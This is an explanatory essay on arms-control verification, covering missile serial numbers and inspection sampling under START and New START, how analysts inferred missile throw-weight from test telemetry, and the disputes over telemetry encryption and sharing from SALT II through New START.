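C(N, n) is the number of samples of n missiles that inspectors could draw from N, and C(N − k, n) is the number of those samples that contain only listed missiles. The fraction is therefore the chance of missing every unlisted missile. With 300 missiles, 10 of them unlisted, and 30 readings, that chance is about 0.34, so the chance of finding at least one is about 66 per cent.

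| Unlisted missiles among 300 | 30 readings | 60 readings | 90 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 68% | 83% |
| 10 | 66% | 90% | 97% |

If the missiles had no serial numbers, inspectors on these visits would find nothing wrong as long as each site held no more missiles than its owner had declared.

Real readings were less random than the formula assumes. Each side could make 15 inspections a year to check updated data or look for secret missile assembly, and these also had to cover silos, submarines and bombers. At a base for road-mobile missiles, inspectors chose one restricted area, so three visits might produce at most 30 readings. But if all ten unlisted missiles were in one of 30 such areas, three visits would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding them.

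The host also had some warning. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors announced their arrival at least 16 hours ahead and named the site between four and 24 hours after they were due to land. A government with unlisted missiles at several bases had most of a day to move them, but it didn't know which base the inspectors would choose, so it would have had to clear every base. Satellites might have detected the traffic.

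The formula fails if unlisted missiles never come to a declared site, because k is then zero among the missiles inspectors can reach. Their chance of finding an unlisted missile is zero even if they read every serial number in the declared force.

Fetter and Garwin suggested dealing with this by letting inspectors search random parts of the deployment area, a measure START did not include. In their example, a country hides 100 untagged missiles there. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area and has a 20 per cent chance of spotting any missile within it. Four inspections a year would then have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one missile within two years. If the country hid only ten missiles, the chance would be about 15 per cent.

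They also doubted that inspectors would ever see an untagged missile, because a government about to be exposed would find an excuse to delay or refuse the visit. The refusal would be the main evidence. They thought the greater benefit was forcing a cheat to keep its extra missiles away from every declared factory, workshop and test range, and to run secret ones of its own. Such a system is expensive, and more people have to know about it.

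### Two missiles with one number

The owner could weaken this benefit by giving an extra missile the same number as a declared one. Inspectors would detect the duplicate if they found both missiles in one restricted area, or if they read the number at a base that did not match the list. To avoid this, the owner could keep one missile in the forest while the other was in the garage, and swap them when one needed repair, so that each inspection found a single missile with a valid number in the right place. The extra missile could then use the declared workshops, which an unlisted missile could not do safely. A tag that nobody could copy would have prevented this.

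Monitors at factory gates provided some of the missing protection. START let the United States keep monitors at the mobile missile assembly plants in Votkinsk and in Pavlograd, Ukraine. The Soviet Union could do the same at the plant in Promontory, Utah, that made the first stage of the Peacekeeper. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the host had to fence the factory and send everything large enough to be a missile through one gate with at most one railway line. The factory could have two other road exits, which the monitors could also watch, and four exits for people that were too narrow for a missile.

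Monitors at Votkinsk counted everything that left the factory, so two new missiles with the same number would both have had to pass them. This made the numbers on new missiles much more trustworthy than their simplicity suggests. For missiles built before monitoring began, the list depended on the owner's first declaration. The monitors also could not see a secret factory elsewhere or a workshop that altered a number later.

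### New START's wider numbering and missing monitors

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, New START extended unique identifiers to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber, including missiles in storage. The owner also had to copy a deployed missile's number onto or near its launcher. Under START, inspectors could not read the number of a missile in a silo, because a crew would have had to lift the missile out.

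New START did not continue the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critique of the treaty's verification, describes factory monitoring as one of the rights that START had given the United States. Without it, no independent observer could confirm that each new missile had its own number. Numbering more types of missile did not solve this, since a factory willing to use a number twice can do so on any type.

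The Obama administration replied more generally that checks could be simpler and cheaper partly because both sides had learned so much from 15 years of START, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that identifiers and movement notices together help inspectors, and cites testimony by Robert Gates, the defence secretary, that inspections would supply all the data needed to verify compliance. This answer is reasonable for missiles in regular service, because a false number has to match the reported place and date whenever an inspector reads it, but it is weak for a missile that leaves the factory with a duplicate serial number and goes straight into hiding.

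START had limited the number of mobile missiles kept in reserve, but New START did not. It capped launchers and bombers at 800, and the New Paradigms Forum's *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* objects that a missile outside a launcher did not count toward this cap. Russia could therefore have legally built up a large reserve as long as it declared each missile. The United States would have known the size of the declared reserve from the serial numbers.

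The Congressional Research Service reports that in the treaty's first eleven months, the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications and carried out 33 inspections. With about 50 notifications for every inspection, each side had to trust most of what the other reported or check it by satellite. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, American inspectors could no longer read the serial numbers on Russian missiles, though the missiles presumably still carried them.

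## What do a missile's test signals reveal, and what happened when they were encrypted?

American analysts learned how much a missile could carry and how many warheads it could release mainly from telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. A serial number identifies a missile but does not show these capabilities, and neither does a photograph of a closed canister.

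The owner needs these measurements because engineers cannot examine a missile's working parts after launch, and a failed test may leave only wreckage. Sensors on board record acceleration, engine pressure, fuel flow and other data, and the missile transmits each measurement on its own channel. Robinson (1979), in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, put the total at about 50 channels for an ICBM test.

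Anyone with a suitable antenna and a clear line of sight to the missile can record the same signals. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a National Security Agency history, describes American antennas on ships, aircraft and land. A station on Shemya Island in Alaska covered the Kamchatka peninsula, where Soviet test warheads came down. The centre that coordinated this work recorded 1,045 Soviet missile launches in 1978, including 108 ICBM and SLBM launches, according to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*.

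The start of a flight was the hardest part to record because the curve of the Earth hid the launch pad. A missile has to climb nearly 80 kilometres before it is in the line of sight of a sea-level receiver 1,000 kilometres away. At 2,000 kilometres, it has to climb more than 300, and by then its main stages may have finished burning. A listening post close to the launch site was therefore very valuable.

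### Reading the signals without a key

Soviet engineers knew which channel carried which measurement and how to convert each trace into units of pressure or flow. American analysts had to work without this information, and *Telemetry Analysis*, a declassified CIA article by Brandwein, explains how they did it.

Analysts looked first for acceleration, because every test flight measures it. When a rocket burns fuel at a steady rate with constant thrust, its acceleration follows a known curve that steepens as the missile gets lighter. Once they had found a trace with that shape, they looked for another with the same small wobbles. This was probably the pressure in the engine's combustion chamber, since pressure determines thrust. Engine shutdown helped to identify other traces. Pressure in the fuel system drops to zero in less than a second, but the turbine that drives the pumps takes four to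 eight seconds to stop, so a trace that died away slowly was probably turbine speed.

These cross-checks would also have made it hard to broadcast convincing false data, because the false channels would have had to agree with one another and with the flight path that American radars measured.

### From a jump in acceleration to a weight

Acceleration is thrust divided by mass. If an engine burns q kilograms of fuel a second, and T is the moment when the missile's mass would reach zero if the engine kept burning, the mass at time t is

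m = q × (T − t)

A missile runs out of fuel before T, the time when its mass would reach zero, but analysts can find T by extending the acceleration curve until it becomes infinitely steep. In Brandwein's example, a second stage ignites 105 seconds after launch and burns out at 250 seconds, and the extended curve reaches infinity at 308. The fuel burned is proportional to the 145 seconds of burning, and the mass left at burnout to the remaining 58 seconds. So for every 145 kilograms of fuel burned, 58 kilograms remained, or 29 per cent of the mass at ignition.

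This is only a ratio, but if analysts also know that the engine burned 100 kilograms of fuel a second, they can calculate that it used 14,500 kilograms and that 5,800 kilograms of the missile's mass remained. That remainder includes the empty stage, so the payload must weigh less than 5,800 kilograms.

The release of a re-entry vehicle gives a more precise figure. A missile with MIRVs typically has a small manoeuvring stage that aims the re-entry vehicles and releases them one at a time. If its engine is running at constant thrust during a release, the stage suddenly becomes lighter and its acceleration jumps. The re-entry vehicle's share of the mass just before release is

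share = 1 − (acceleration before ÷ acceleration after)

The table shows an invented test with three releases. It leaves out the fuel burned between releases, which would make the acceleration rise slowly between jumps.

| Release | Acceleration before (m/s²) | Acceleration after (m/s²) | Share of remaining mass | Weight if thrust is 3,000 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.11 | 10% | 300 kg |
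| Second | 1.11 | 1.25 | 11% | 300 kg |
| Third | 1.25 | 1.43 | 12.5% | 300 kg |

The shares alone show that the three re-entry vehicles weigh the same and that each made up a tenth of the original load. But the same accelerations would fit 100-kilogram re-entry vehicles on a stage with a third of the thrust. To calculate the weight, analysts need either the thrust or the fuel flow. A thrust of 3,000 newtons divided by an acceleration of 1.00 m/s² gives a starting mass of 3,000 kilograms. Fuel flow gives the same answer. If the engine burns 1.5 kilograms a second and the acceleration curve before the first release, extended forward, would reach infinity after 2,000 seconds, the starting mass is 1.5 × 2,000, or 3,000 kilograms.

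When no channel gave the flow directly, analysts could sometimes work it out from the size of the fuel tanks. Fuel sloshes at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration, and a slight ripple in the fuel-level readings shows that rate. The pipe that carries fuel past the lower tank vibrates like an organ pipe, at a pitch that depends on its length. Together these give the tank's dimensions, and dividing its volume by the time it takes to empty gives the flow. Brandwein warned that each result rested on earlier ones, so a mistake would affect the later results. If the estimated flow is 10 per cent too high, every weight calculated from it will also be 10 per cent too high.

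Much of this worked only for liquid-fuelled missiles, which included every major Soviet ballistic missile when Brandwein wrote. A solid-fuel missile has no tanks or pumps, so analysts have fewer ways to infer a measurement they cannot receive.

### The limits that depended on these signals

SALT II defined a missile's throw-weight as the combined weight of its re-entry vehicles, the device that aims and releases them, and its penetration aids, such as decoys. In the invented test, this would be the 3,000 kilograms on the small stage at the start. Several of the treaty's limits depended on throw-weight or on what happened during a release, and some of these limits were much easier to check than others.

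| Rule in SALT II | What analysts needed | Was a ratio or count enough? |
|---|---|---|
| An SS-18 could carry no more than ten re-entry vehicles | The number of releases in its tests | Yes |
| An existing type of ICBM with one re-entry vehicle and a device to aim it had to devote at least half its throw-weight to that vehicle | The vehicle's share of the mass | Yes |
| No new ICBM could be heavier than the heaviest one already deployed | Launch-weight and throw-weight | No |
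| Each side could test only one new type of light ICBM | Size, weight, number of stages and type of fuel | No |

The rule on releases also counted a release whenever a missile went through the manoeuvre of aiming and releasing a re-entry vehicle, even if nothing separated. Otherwise the Soviet Union could have released ten re-entry vehicles from an SS-18, practised the movements for four more, and later deployed the SS-18 with fourteen.

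The half-weight rule was meant to stop a country from testing a missile with one small warhead and plenty of unused capacity, then adding more warheads later. An analyst could check compliance without knowing the stage's thrust, because releasing a re-entry vehicle that made up half the throw-weight would roughly double the stage's acceleration if it had used little fuel.

### "Whenever such denial impedes verification"

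The United States was already complaining about encrypted telemetry under SALT I. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) describes the charge that the Soviet Union had encrypted data from tests of the SS-20. American analysts later decoded the signals and concluded that the missile had carried about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms) of ballast. Replacing the ballast with fuel would have given the SS-20 intercontinental range. Robinson reports that the Soviet Union stopped encrypting after the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission.

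Encryption became a serious issue in the SALT II talks in July 1978, when the Soviet Union tested an SS-18 that sent much of its data in code. American negotiators sought a ban that autumn but failed to get one. The Soviet delegation maintained that telemetry was irrelevant to verification.

Shortly before Christmas, Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, reached a compromise to ban only encryption that impeded verification. But on 22 December Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that Gromyko had not yet acknowledged that withholding telemetry could ever impede verification. The next day Vance told Gromyko that the practice used on 29 July would do so. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), Vance reported only that Gromyko "did not contradict" this.

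The Soviet Union had tested another SS-18 with coded telemetry on 21 December, while the two ministers were meeting. Washington told Moscow that this was an example of what the new clause would ban, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979). Officials already worried that the clause did not specify which information was necessary. Some also thought that Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, was exaggerating how much the data mattered.

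The final text let each side encrypt its telemetry, but banned deliberate denial of it "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". It listed no measurements and did not mention the July and December tests, so Gromyko's silence was the closest the two governments had come to agreeing on an example.

Both countries had reasons to keep some test data secret. Soviet negotiators said they should be allowed to encrypt data on accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. In *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*, Brandwein (1972) warned a CIA colleague in July 1972 that the US Air Force planned to encrypt telemetry from all American missile tests by 1974, which might violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban on concealment.

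Nobody outside the Soviet Union could tell what an encrypted channel contained. An American official asked Robinson how the United States could be certain that the encrypted channels were irrelevant, and gave fuel flow as an example of data it might lose. Without fuel flow or thrust, analysts could still calculate each re-entry vehicle's share of the mass, but they would struggle to calculate its weight.

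General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, called the compromise a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He complained that the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty, then refused to include the provisions that would have covered it. He overstated the problem, since SALT II did limit throw-weight, launch-weight and the number of re-entry vehicles. But he was right that the clause did not guarantee access to any particular measurement.

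The Soviet Union was also developing a way to avoid broadcasting at all, called encapsulation. The missile would record its measurements on tape and drop the tape by parachute in a capsule that homed in on a beacon. Robinson reported that the draft treaty did not specifically prohibit this. The signed text mentioned encryption only as one example of denying telemetry, so it arguably covered encapsulation too, but again only if encapsulation impeded verification.

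### The listening posts in Iran

The CIA had been recording Soviet launches from two sites in northern Iran. The second opened on a mountaintop in 1964 and was much closer to the Tyuratam test range (now Baikonur) than other American stations, according to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*. A former CIA official put the distance at about 600 miles (970 kilometres) in a letter included in the CIA's *Press Clippings July 1979*. Both sites closed during the 1979 revolution, a few months before Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II.

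Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the loss made the administration's claims about verification a "fraud". The posts had operated around the clock, and their warnings gave the United States time to send aircraft from Alaska to observe the end of a flight. The administration hoped to use U-2 aircraft instead, but they could not stay in the air all day or carry as much equipment. It planned to base them in Pakistan, but that plan became doubtful when Washington cut off aid over the Pakistani nuclear programme.

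Harold Brown, the defence secretary, argued that the monitoring gap was tolerable. In a statement printed with the New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), he estimated that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but that the United States could regain enough capacity to verify SALT II in about a year. A new or modified Soviet ICBM would need about 20 test flights over several years, so analysts could miss some and still assess the missile. If the flights were spread evenly over four years, for example, about five would fall within the one-year gap, leaving about 15 to monitor.

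Officials also disclosed that the United States had tracked an SS-18 flight in April without the Iranian posts, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* reported. This was weaker evidence, because tracking a missile's path does not reveal its weight.

Brown's argument was reasonable for flights that American receivers happened to miss, but it did not work for encryption. If the Soviet Union encrypted the same channel on all 20 flights, analysts would learn no more about that measurement from the twentieth flight than from the first.

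### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

The most important dispute over encryption concerned the SS-25, the road-mobile missile that later appeared in the INF and START displays. SALT II allowed each side to test one new type of light ICBM. The Soviet Union used its allowance for the SS-24 and described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s that also carried a single warhead. The Reagan administration called the SS-25 a second new type, which the treaty prohibited.

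Under the treaty, an ICBM was new if it differed from older types in its number of stages or in the type of fuel in any stage. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. The SS-13 and SS-25 both had three solid-fuel stages, so whether the SS-25 was new depended on its size and weight. The treaty allowed larger reductions in weight if the owner had removed re-entry vehicles or decoys, but the United States objected to an increase, saying the SS-25 could carry more than the SS-13.

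A margin of 5 per cent was demanding. If the SS-13 had a throw-weight of 600 kilograms, a modernised version could have at most 630. The treaty gave no figures for either missile, so analysts had to estimate the old one from earlier evidence and the new one from mostly encrypted signals. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* says that the Soviet Union encrypted more than 90 per cent of the SS-25's test data. In January 1984 President Reagan included encryption in a list of seven Soviet violations sent to Congress.

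A secret American report from the same year, described by Gertz (1985) in *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, recorded the Soviet response in the Standing Consultative Commission. The Soviet commissioner denied concealing data from an SS-25 test and added that neither country was strictly obliged to follow SALT II, because it had never been ratified. The Soviets also asked the Americans to specify which measurements they could not receive.

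The United States refused, because the answer would have shown the Soviet Union the limits of its listening equipment. But without an answer, the Soviet side could say that it did not know which data the Americans lacked. Whether encryption "impeded" verification depended partly on what the United States could learn by other means, and only the United States knew that. The secret report said that there were no other normally available sources of data on the SS-25, the SS-24 or the submarine-launched SS-N-20, and that the Soviets must have known this.

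The two American charges were also awkward to make together. If analysts could show that the SS-25 was a new type, the Soviet Union could reply that encryption had not stopped them from checking. If analysts could not show this, the United States had a stronger case about encryption but a weaker one about the missile. Both charges could be true, because encryption can make checking harder without making it impossible, but the treaty did not specify how much harder it had to become to count as a violation.

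The Soviet Union called the SS-25 an SS-13, which also brought it under the half-weight rule for existing types. The Reagan administration charged that the missile's re-entry vehicle was too light to comply. The Soviet Union could have helped its case by leaving the acceleration channel unencrypted during a release, which would have shown the re-entry vehicle's share of the mass without revealing the missile's accuracy.

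The Soviet figures in START's data base later strongly supported the American position. They listed a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25, a difference of about 67 per cent. The two treaties defined throw-weight slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The size of the gap may also explain how American analysts reached a firm conclusion from partial data. Even if each estimate had been wrong by 20 per cent, the SS-13 would have come out at no more than 720 kilograms and the SS-25 at no less than 800.

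### What a list would have changed

SALT II required each side to reveal the test data needed for verification, but the two governments never agreed on what that included. The side testing a missile decided before each flight which channels to encrypt, and the other side could only complain afterwards to a commission that had no power to rule on the question. The treaty could have avoided most of the argument by listing the measurements that had to be sent unencrypted: acceleration, fuel flow or engine thrust, and the time of each release. Encrypting any of these on even one flight would then have been a violation, and the United States would not have had to explain which other signals it could intercept.

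A list has drawbacks too, because it tells the testing side what the other side's analysts rely on and can go out of date when engineers change their instruments. American agencies disagreed about this while preparing for START. *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990), a set of papers from the NRO, the office that ran American spy satellites, records that Admiral William Studeman, the director of the National Security Agency, favoured negotiating detailed technical parameters from the beginning. The NRO preferred to require practices "sufficient" for monitoring.

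That wording sounds much like SALT II's, but the NRO wanted the treaty to define "sufficient" by current Soviet practice in transmitter power and signal format. Both sides could observe that practice and could have compared later tests with it. The standard was not ideal, since the NRO considered the data it was then collecting "adequate but not robust". The NRO also recommended a regular exchange of tapes. START adopted the exchange and banned most encryption, so neither side had to prove that a particular coded channel had impeded its work.

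## How did START open test signals, and why did New START keep only a sample?

Under Article X of START, a side that tested an ICBM or SLBM had to take measurements on board, broadcast all of them in a form the other side could read, and later hand over a recording. According to the US government's analysis, published by the Federation of American Scientists, it had to provide the recording even if the missile transmitted nothing.

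Telemetry mattered more under START than under SALT II because START capped total throw-weight and used flight tests to determine how many warheads a new type of missile counted as carrying. The count started from the largest number of re-entry vehicles that the type had released, or simulated releasing, in one test. Unless the missile had a fundamentally new front-end design, the count also could not be lower than 40 per cent of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A new missile with a throw-weight of 3,200 kilograms and re-entry vehicles of 300 kilograms would count as carrying at least four warheads (0.4 × 3,200 ÷ 300 = 4.27), even if it had only flown with two. Analysts needed telemetry to check both weights.

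The side testing a missile still chose what to measure and how to transmit it. It could have flown the missile without measuring acceleration, but its own engineers needed that measurement. START would also still have required it to give the other side an estimate.

### Closing off the ways to hide a signal

Article X banned any activity that denied the other side full access to the data, and named four examples. Two of them, encryption and encapsulation, had caused trouble under SALT II. The third was jamming, interference that the tester creates on the missile's own frequencies. The fourth was narrow beaming, in which the missile sends a beam so narrow that only receivers in a few places can pick it up. In a joint statement two days before the signing, the two sides said that missiles had to broadcast in nearly all directions.

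On the same day, each side promised as a gesture of goodwill to stop encrypting and jamming its test signals 120 days after signature, without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The promise would last a year at most. START took effect only in December 1994, so unless the two governments renewed the promise, it expired about two years before then.

Space launches were another possible way around the rules. Old ballistic missiles can carry satellites, owners could encrypt a satellite's signals once it was in orbit, and inspectors had no right to visit space launch sites. START therefore banned the use of those sites to flight-test ICBMs and SLBMs with re-entry vehicles.

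The rules applied to a missile's first stage even when the launch was not a weapons test. A US Army information paper, *Historic Background*, explains that the Army used surplus missile motors to launch payloads for its missile defence work. If the first stage came from a type such as Minuteman III, the Army had to leave the booster's data unencrypted.

### What came with the tape

A recording is of little use without its format. A missile's transmitter reads each sensor in turn, writes the reading as a "word" with a fixed number of bits, and sends the words in a repeating block called a frame. A hypothetical missile that sends 50 frames a second, each with 100 8-bit words, would transmit 40,000 bits a second, or 12 million in a five-minute flight. An analyst who doesn't know where each frame begins cannot tell which bits came from which sensor. But if the tester reveals that word 17 holds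 acceleration and that each unit stands for 0.5 m/s², the analyst can convert a reading of 120 to 60 m/s².

START's telemetry protocol required the tester to supply this key. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the key included the length of words and frames, the markers that separate frames, the position of every measurement, and any conversion applied to a reading before broadcast. The tester could label most measurements with a code instead of a name. It had to name and explain only those needed to work out the missile's acceleration, when its stages separated, and when each release was ordered and carried out. The tester could leave fuel flow unnamed, so analysts still had to identify it from the shape of its trace.

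The tester also had to supply an acceleration profile, its own calculation of the missile's acceleration throughout the flight. The profile gave at least five values a second, with a precision better than 0.1 m/s² where possible. According to the State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information*, it had to continue for at least ten seconds after the last release unless the missile had stopped responding to its controls.

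That precision was barely enough for some purposes. In the earlier hypothetical example of weighing a re-entry vehicle, the first release raised the acceleration from 1.00 to 1.11 m/s². An error of nearly 0.1 m/s² could almost hide that increase. The raw readings on the tape might show it more clearly, and analysts knew from the list of release times where to look.

### Why analysts wanted both the broadcast and the tape

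Intercepting the broadcast was still useful even if the tape held everything, because the tape came from the side under observation, which had weeks to edit it. An intercepted signal was independent evidence, but it was usually incomplete. Distant receivers missed the early part of a flight, and reception could fade later.

The Soviet tape filled gaps in the American recordings, and the recordings helped analysts check the tape. If American receivers recorded only the middle third of a Soviet flight, analysts could compare that third with the tape. A match would give them good reason to trust the rest, because the Soviet side could not be sure which parts the Americans had recorded. A forger would have had to guess which parts were safe to alter, and the altered data would still have had to pass the cross-checks between channels.

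Comparing the tape with the broadcast could not expose data that were false before they left the missile. For example, if the tester had reduced every acceleration reading by 10 per cent before broadcasting it, the tape would still have matched the broadcast. Hiding this change would have violated the duty to disclose conversions, and radar gave analysts some chance of noticing it.

In its 1990 papers, the NRO, which operated American satellites, treated unchanged Soviet broadcasting practice as its minimum requirement and tapes as only an "enhancement". At the request of National Security Council staff, it also listed the signal parameters it would want if the United States negotiated detailed rules. These were meant to keep the rate of wrongly received bits low enough for analysts in a high percentage of tests. The government blacked out the list before releasing the memo in 2019.

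A signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so halving the transmitter's power cuts the distance at which a given antenna can read the signal by about 30 per cent. Article X set no minimum power and left the method of transmission to the tester, so it gave the satellites less protection than the NRO wanted. A tester that turned down its transmitter might have claimed to be saving weight or battery capacity, and the other side would have had to argue that the change denied it full access. The other side would still have received the tape, but would have had less intercepted data to check it against.

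### What each side could keep to itself

Both governments wanted to protect some information about their warheads, including how they behaved during descent. START allowed each side to encrypt or encapsulate some data on up to eleven flight tests a year. No more than four of these could involve any one type of missile that had flown with a device for releasing re-entry vehicles. A test that used both methods counted as two.

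| Method | Data it could cover | Tests on which it was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | Measurements made in a re-entry vehicle while hot gas around it blocked radio signals | Any type, within the quotas |
| Encryption | Data from the front section, only after it had separated from the rest of the missile | Retired and former types, plus two tests a year of one existing type |

A side that encrypted data from an existing type had to name that type in advance and could not switch to another until it retired the first. This prevented it from moving the exception each year to the missile of greatest interest. An exemption let the American Minuteman II, an old single-warhead ICBM, record re-entry vehicle data on board throughout the flight, because redesigning the missile would have been difficult and expensive.

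Even encapsulated data had to be shared if the owner recovered the tape. Where possible, the re-entry vehicle also had to broadcast its readings from before and after the radio blackout, and then retransmit some of the readings made during the blackout. The other side could use these broadcasts to check that the tape was authentic.

A tester could have used the exception for encryption to hide other data, for example by sending fuel-flow readings from the booster through a transmitter in the re-entry vehicle and encrypting them as warhead data. Article X therefore banned the re-entry vehicle from broadcasting anything about how the stages or the releasing device worked. Outsiders could not read an encrypted channel to check this, but the tester could encrypt only after separation, so an encrypted signal from a front section that was still attached would have been a violation whatever it contained.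 By separation, the missile had already broadcast most of what analysts needed to estimate its throw-weight.

### Playback machines and faulty tapes

American and Soviet engineers used different recorders, so each side also had to make it possible for the other to play its tapes. Each had to demonstrate its equipment within 120 days of signature and give the other a chance to acquire it. If a side later changed its equipment, it had to demonstrate the new equipment at least 30 days before the first test that used it.

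After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and Russia agreed to supply each other with the machines and install them at their own expense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* includes the terms. The manuals could be in the supplier's language, and neither side could pass the equipment to another country. The United States added some related equipment as a goodwill gesture.

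Originally, the tester had to deliver the tapes and their key within 50 days of a test. It could send copies and combine recordings from several ground stations, but it had to identify any gaps or poor stretches and explain them where possible. If the other side found a tape incomplete or unreadable, it had 45 days to complain. The tester then had 30 days to explain the fault or send a better copy, and if that did not settle the matter, the treaty's joint commission could take it up. This process could take 125 days before the commission became involved. The two sides later gave the tester more time, and the State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002) allows 65 days for the first delivery and 45 for the reply to a complaint.

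An honest tester could have bad tapes, since a receiver can fail or a missile can tumble. The procedure didn't distinguish such accidents from pretexts, but repeated gaps at the moment of release would have been suspicious, and intercepted signals could sometimes have filled those gaps.

### Russia's case against sharing

When negotiations on New START began in 2009, the United States wanted to keep the telemetry exchange and Russia wanted to end it. Russia was testing new missiles, while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. Under START's rules, which applied equally to both sides, Russia would have handed over data on its new missiles and received data on American missiles it already knew.

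Russia also worried about missile defence. *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021), a Russian study that draws on leaked American cables, reports that Russian negotiators saw START's telemetry exchange as a product of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. While that treaty restricted defences, neither side could make much use of the other's data. The United States withdrew from it in 2002, and Russia suspected that telemetry would help American engineers design interceptors. The concern was reasonable in principle, because knowing how fast a missile climbs and when its engines stop helps a defender.

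Russian negotiators also made a weaker complaint, that the United States had got around START by developing the Trident II missile jointly with Britain, which was not a party to the treaty. Semenov notes that Britain tested the missile only rarely.

American negotiators argued that telemetry revealed a missile's throw-weight and how many re-entry vehicles it might carry. The Russians replied that neither side's draft treaty mentioned throw-weight. New START would limit the warheads actually loaded on missiles, which inspectors could count, so a missile's maximum capacity no longer affected the total. When the two governments announced the treaty, Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, conceded that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

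The Senate was one reason the American side persisted. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, wrote during the talks that mostly Republican senators were pressing the administration to keep START's provisions. Semenov writes that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, recalled that after congressional observers visited, she was told to do her best to get telemetry into the treaty. Ellen Tauscher, a senior State Department official, gave a different but compatible reason, saying that the administration had always expected to include telemetry to build confidence.

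The two sides began to settle the issue in January 2010, when the US national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff visited Moscow. The United States gave up the general ban on encryption, and Russia agreed to share data from a few launches. Semenov adds that Russia obtained treaty language on the link between offensive and defensive weapons in return.

### One launch a year

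New START required the two sides to exchange data on an equal number of launches, up to five each a year. By Semenov's figures, the United States was conducting no more than five tests a year and Russia about ten. Russia could have received data on every American test, while the United States could have received data on about half of Russia's.

In practice the number was much lower. Each year from 2012 to 2019, the *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* by the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's joint body, set it at one launch per side. Each exchange covered a launch from the previous year. If Russia kept up its rate of about ten tests a year, the eight exchanges covered roughly a tenth of its launches.

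The data also covered less of each flight. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how to demonstrate playback equipment, and a second agreement signed the same day limited the data each side had to share. The data ran from first-stage ignition to the command that separated the final stage from the device that releases the re-entry vehicles. They ended just before analysts could count the releases and compare the weights of the re-entry vehicles.

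| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | All flight tests, with narrow exceptions for some data | At most five a side each year; one in each exchange from 2012 to 2019 |
| Who chose them | No choice to make | The testing side |
| Encryption | Banned outside the exceptions | Allowed, except for shareable data from launches the tester might offer |
| Warhead releases | Included | Left out |
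| Delivery | Within 50, later 65, days of the test | Within 60 days of the annual decision |

According to Semenov, the exchange also left out data on the acceleration of the stages, which made the shared data useless for missile defence. If Russia only stopped labelling the acceleration channel, this gave it less protection than he suggests, because American analysts had long known how to recognise an acceleration trace by its shape. If the readings were left out altogether, analysts could have learned little about the missile's weight from the recording either.

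The two sides kept the principle of checking a recording against a broadcast. Before a launch that it might offer for exchange, the tester had to tell the other side which frequencies and type of signal it would use. According to the US government's analysis, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA*, this notice would help the receiving side collect the broadcast and confirm that the recording matched it. The tester could not encrypt or jam the shareable part of the signal on such a launch, even if it later chose a different launch for the exchange. The United States may therefore have been able to read more than one Russian test a year, if Russia ever put forward several candidates.

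The recordings arrived long after the launches. The telemetry annex, published by the Department of Defense, required both sides to hand over their data at the same time, within 60 days of the commission's decision. The commission made its decision on 2015 launches on 19 April 2016, so a recording of a January 2015 launch could have arrived more than 16 months after the flight.

By 2012, playing the recordings required little special equipment. That September, the two sides listed two playback devices they would let each other buy, one made in St Petersburg and the other in Maryland. The Maryland device came with a keyboard, a mouse and two cables.

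### Could the tester choose an uninformative launch?

Critics in Washington expected Russia to share data from its ageing missiles and encrypt tests of new ones. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, made this prediction and called one exchange a year a bad precedent. The rules allowed Russia to be this selective. According to Semenov, Russia's ratification law went further and permitted exchanges only on existing types of weapon. The commission's published decisions do not name the missiles, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the prediction came true.

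The right to choose which launches to share mattered more than the number shared. Suppose Russia made ten tests a year and wanted to hide something in three of them. If Russia chose which test to share, it could avoid those three every year. If the United States instead picked one of the ten at random after each year ended, it would have about a 94 per cent chance over eight years of picking at least one test in which Russia wanted to hide something (1 − 0.7^8). Russia would also have to leave all ten unencrypted, because it could not know which one the United States would pick.

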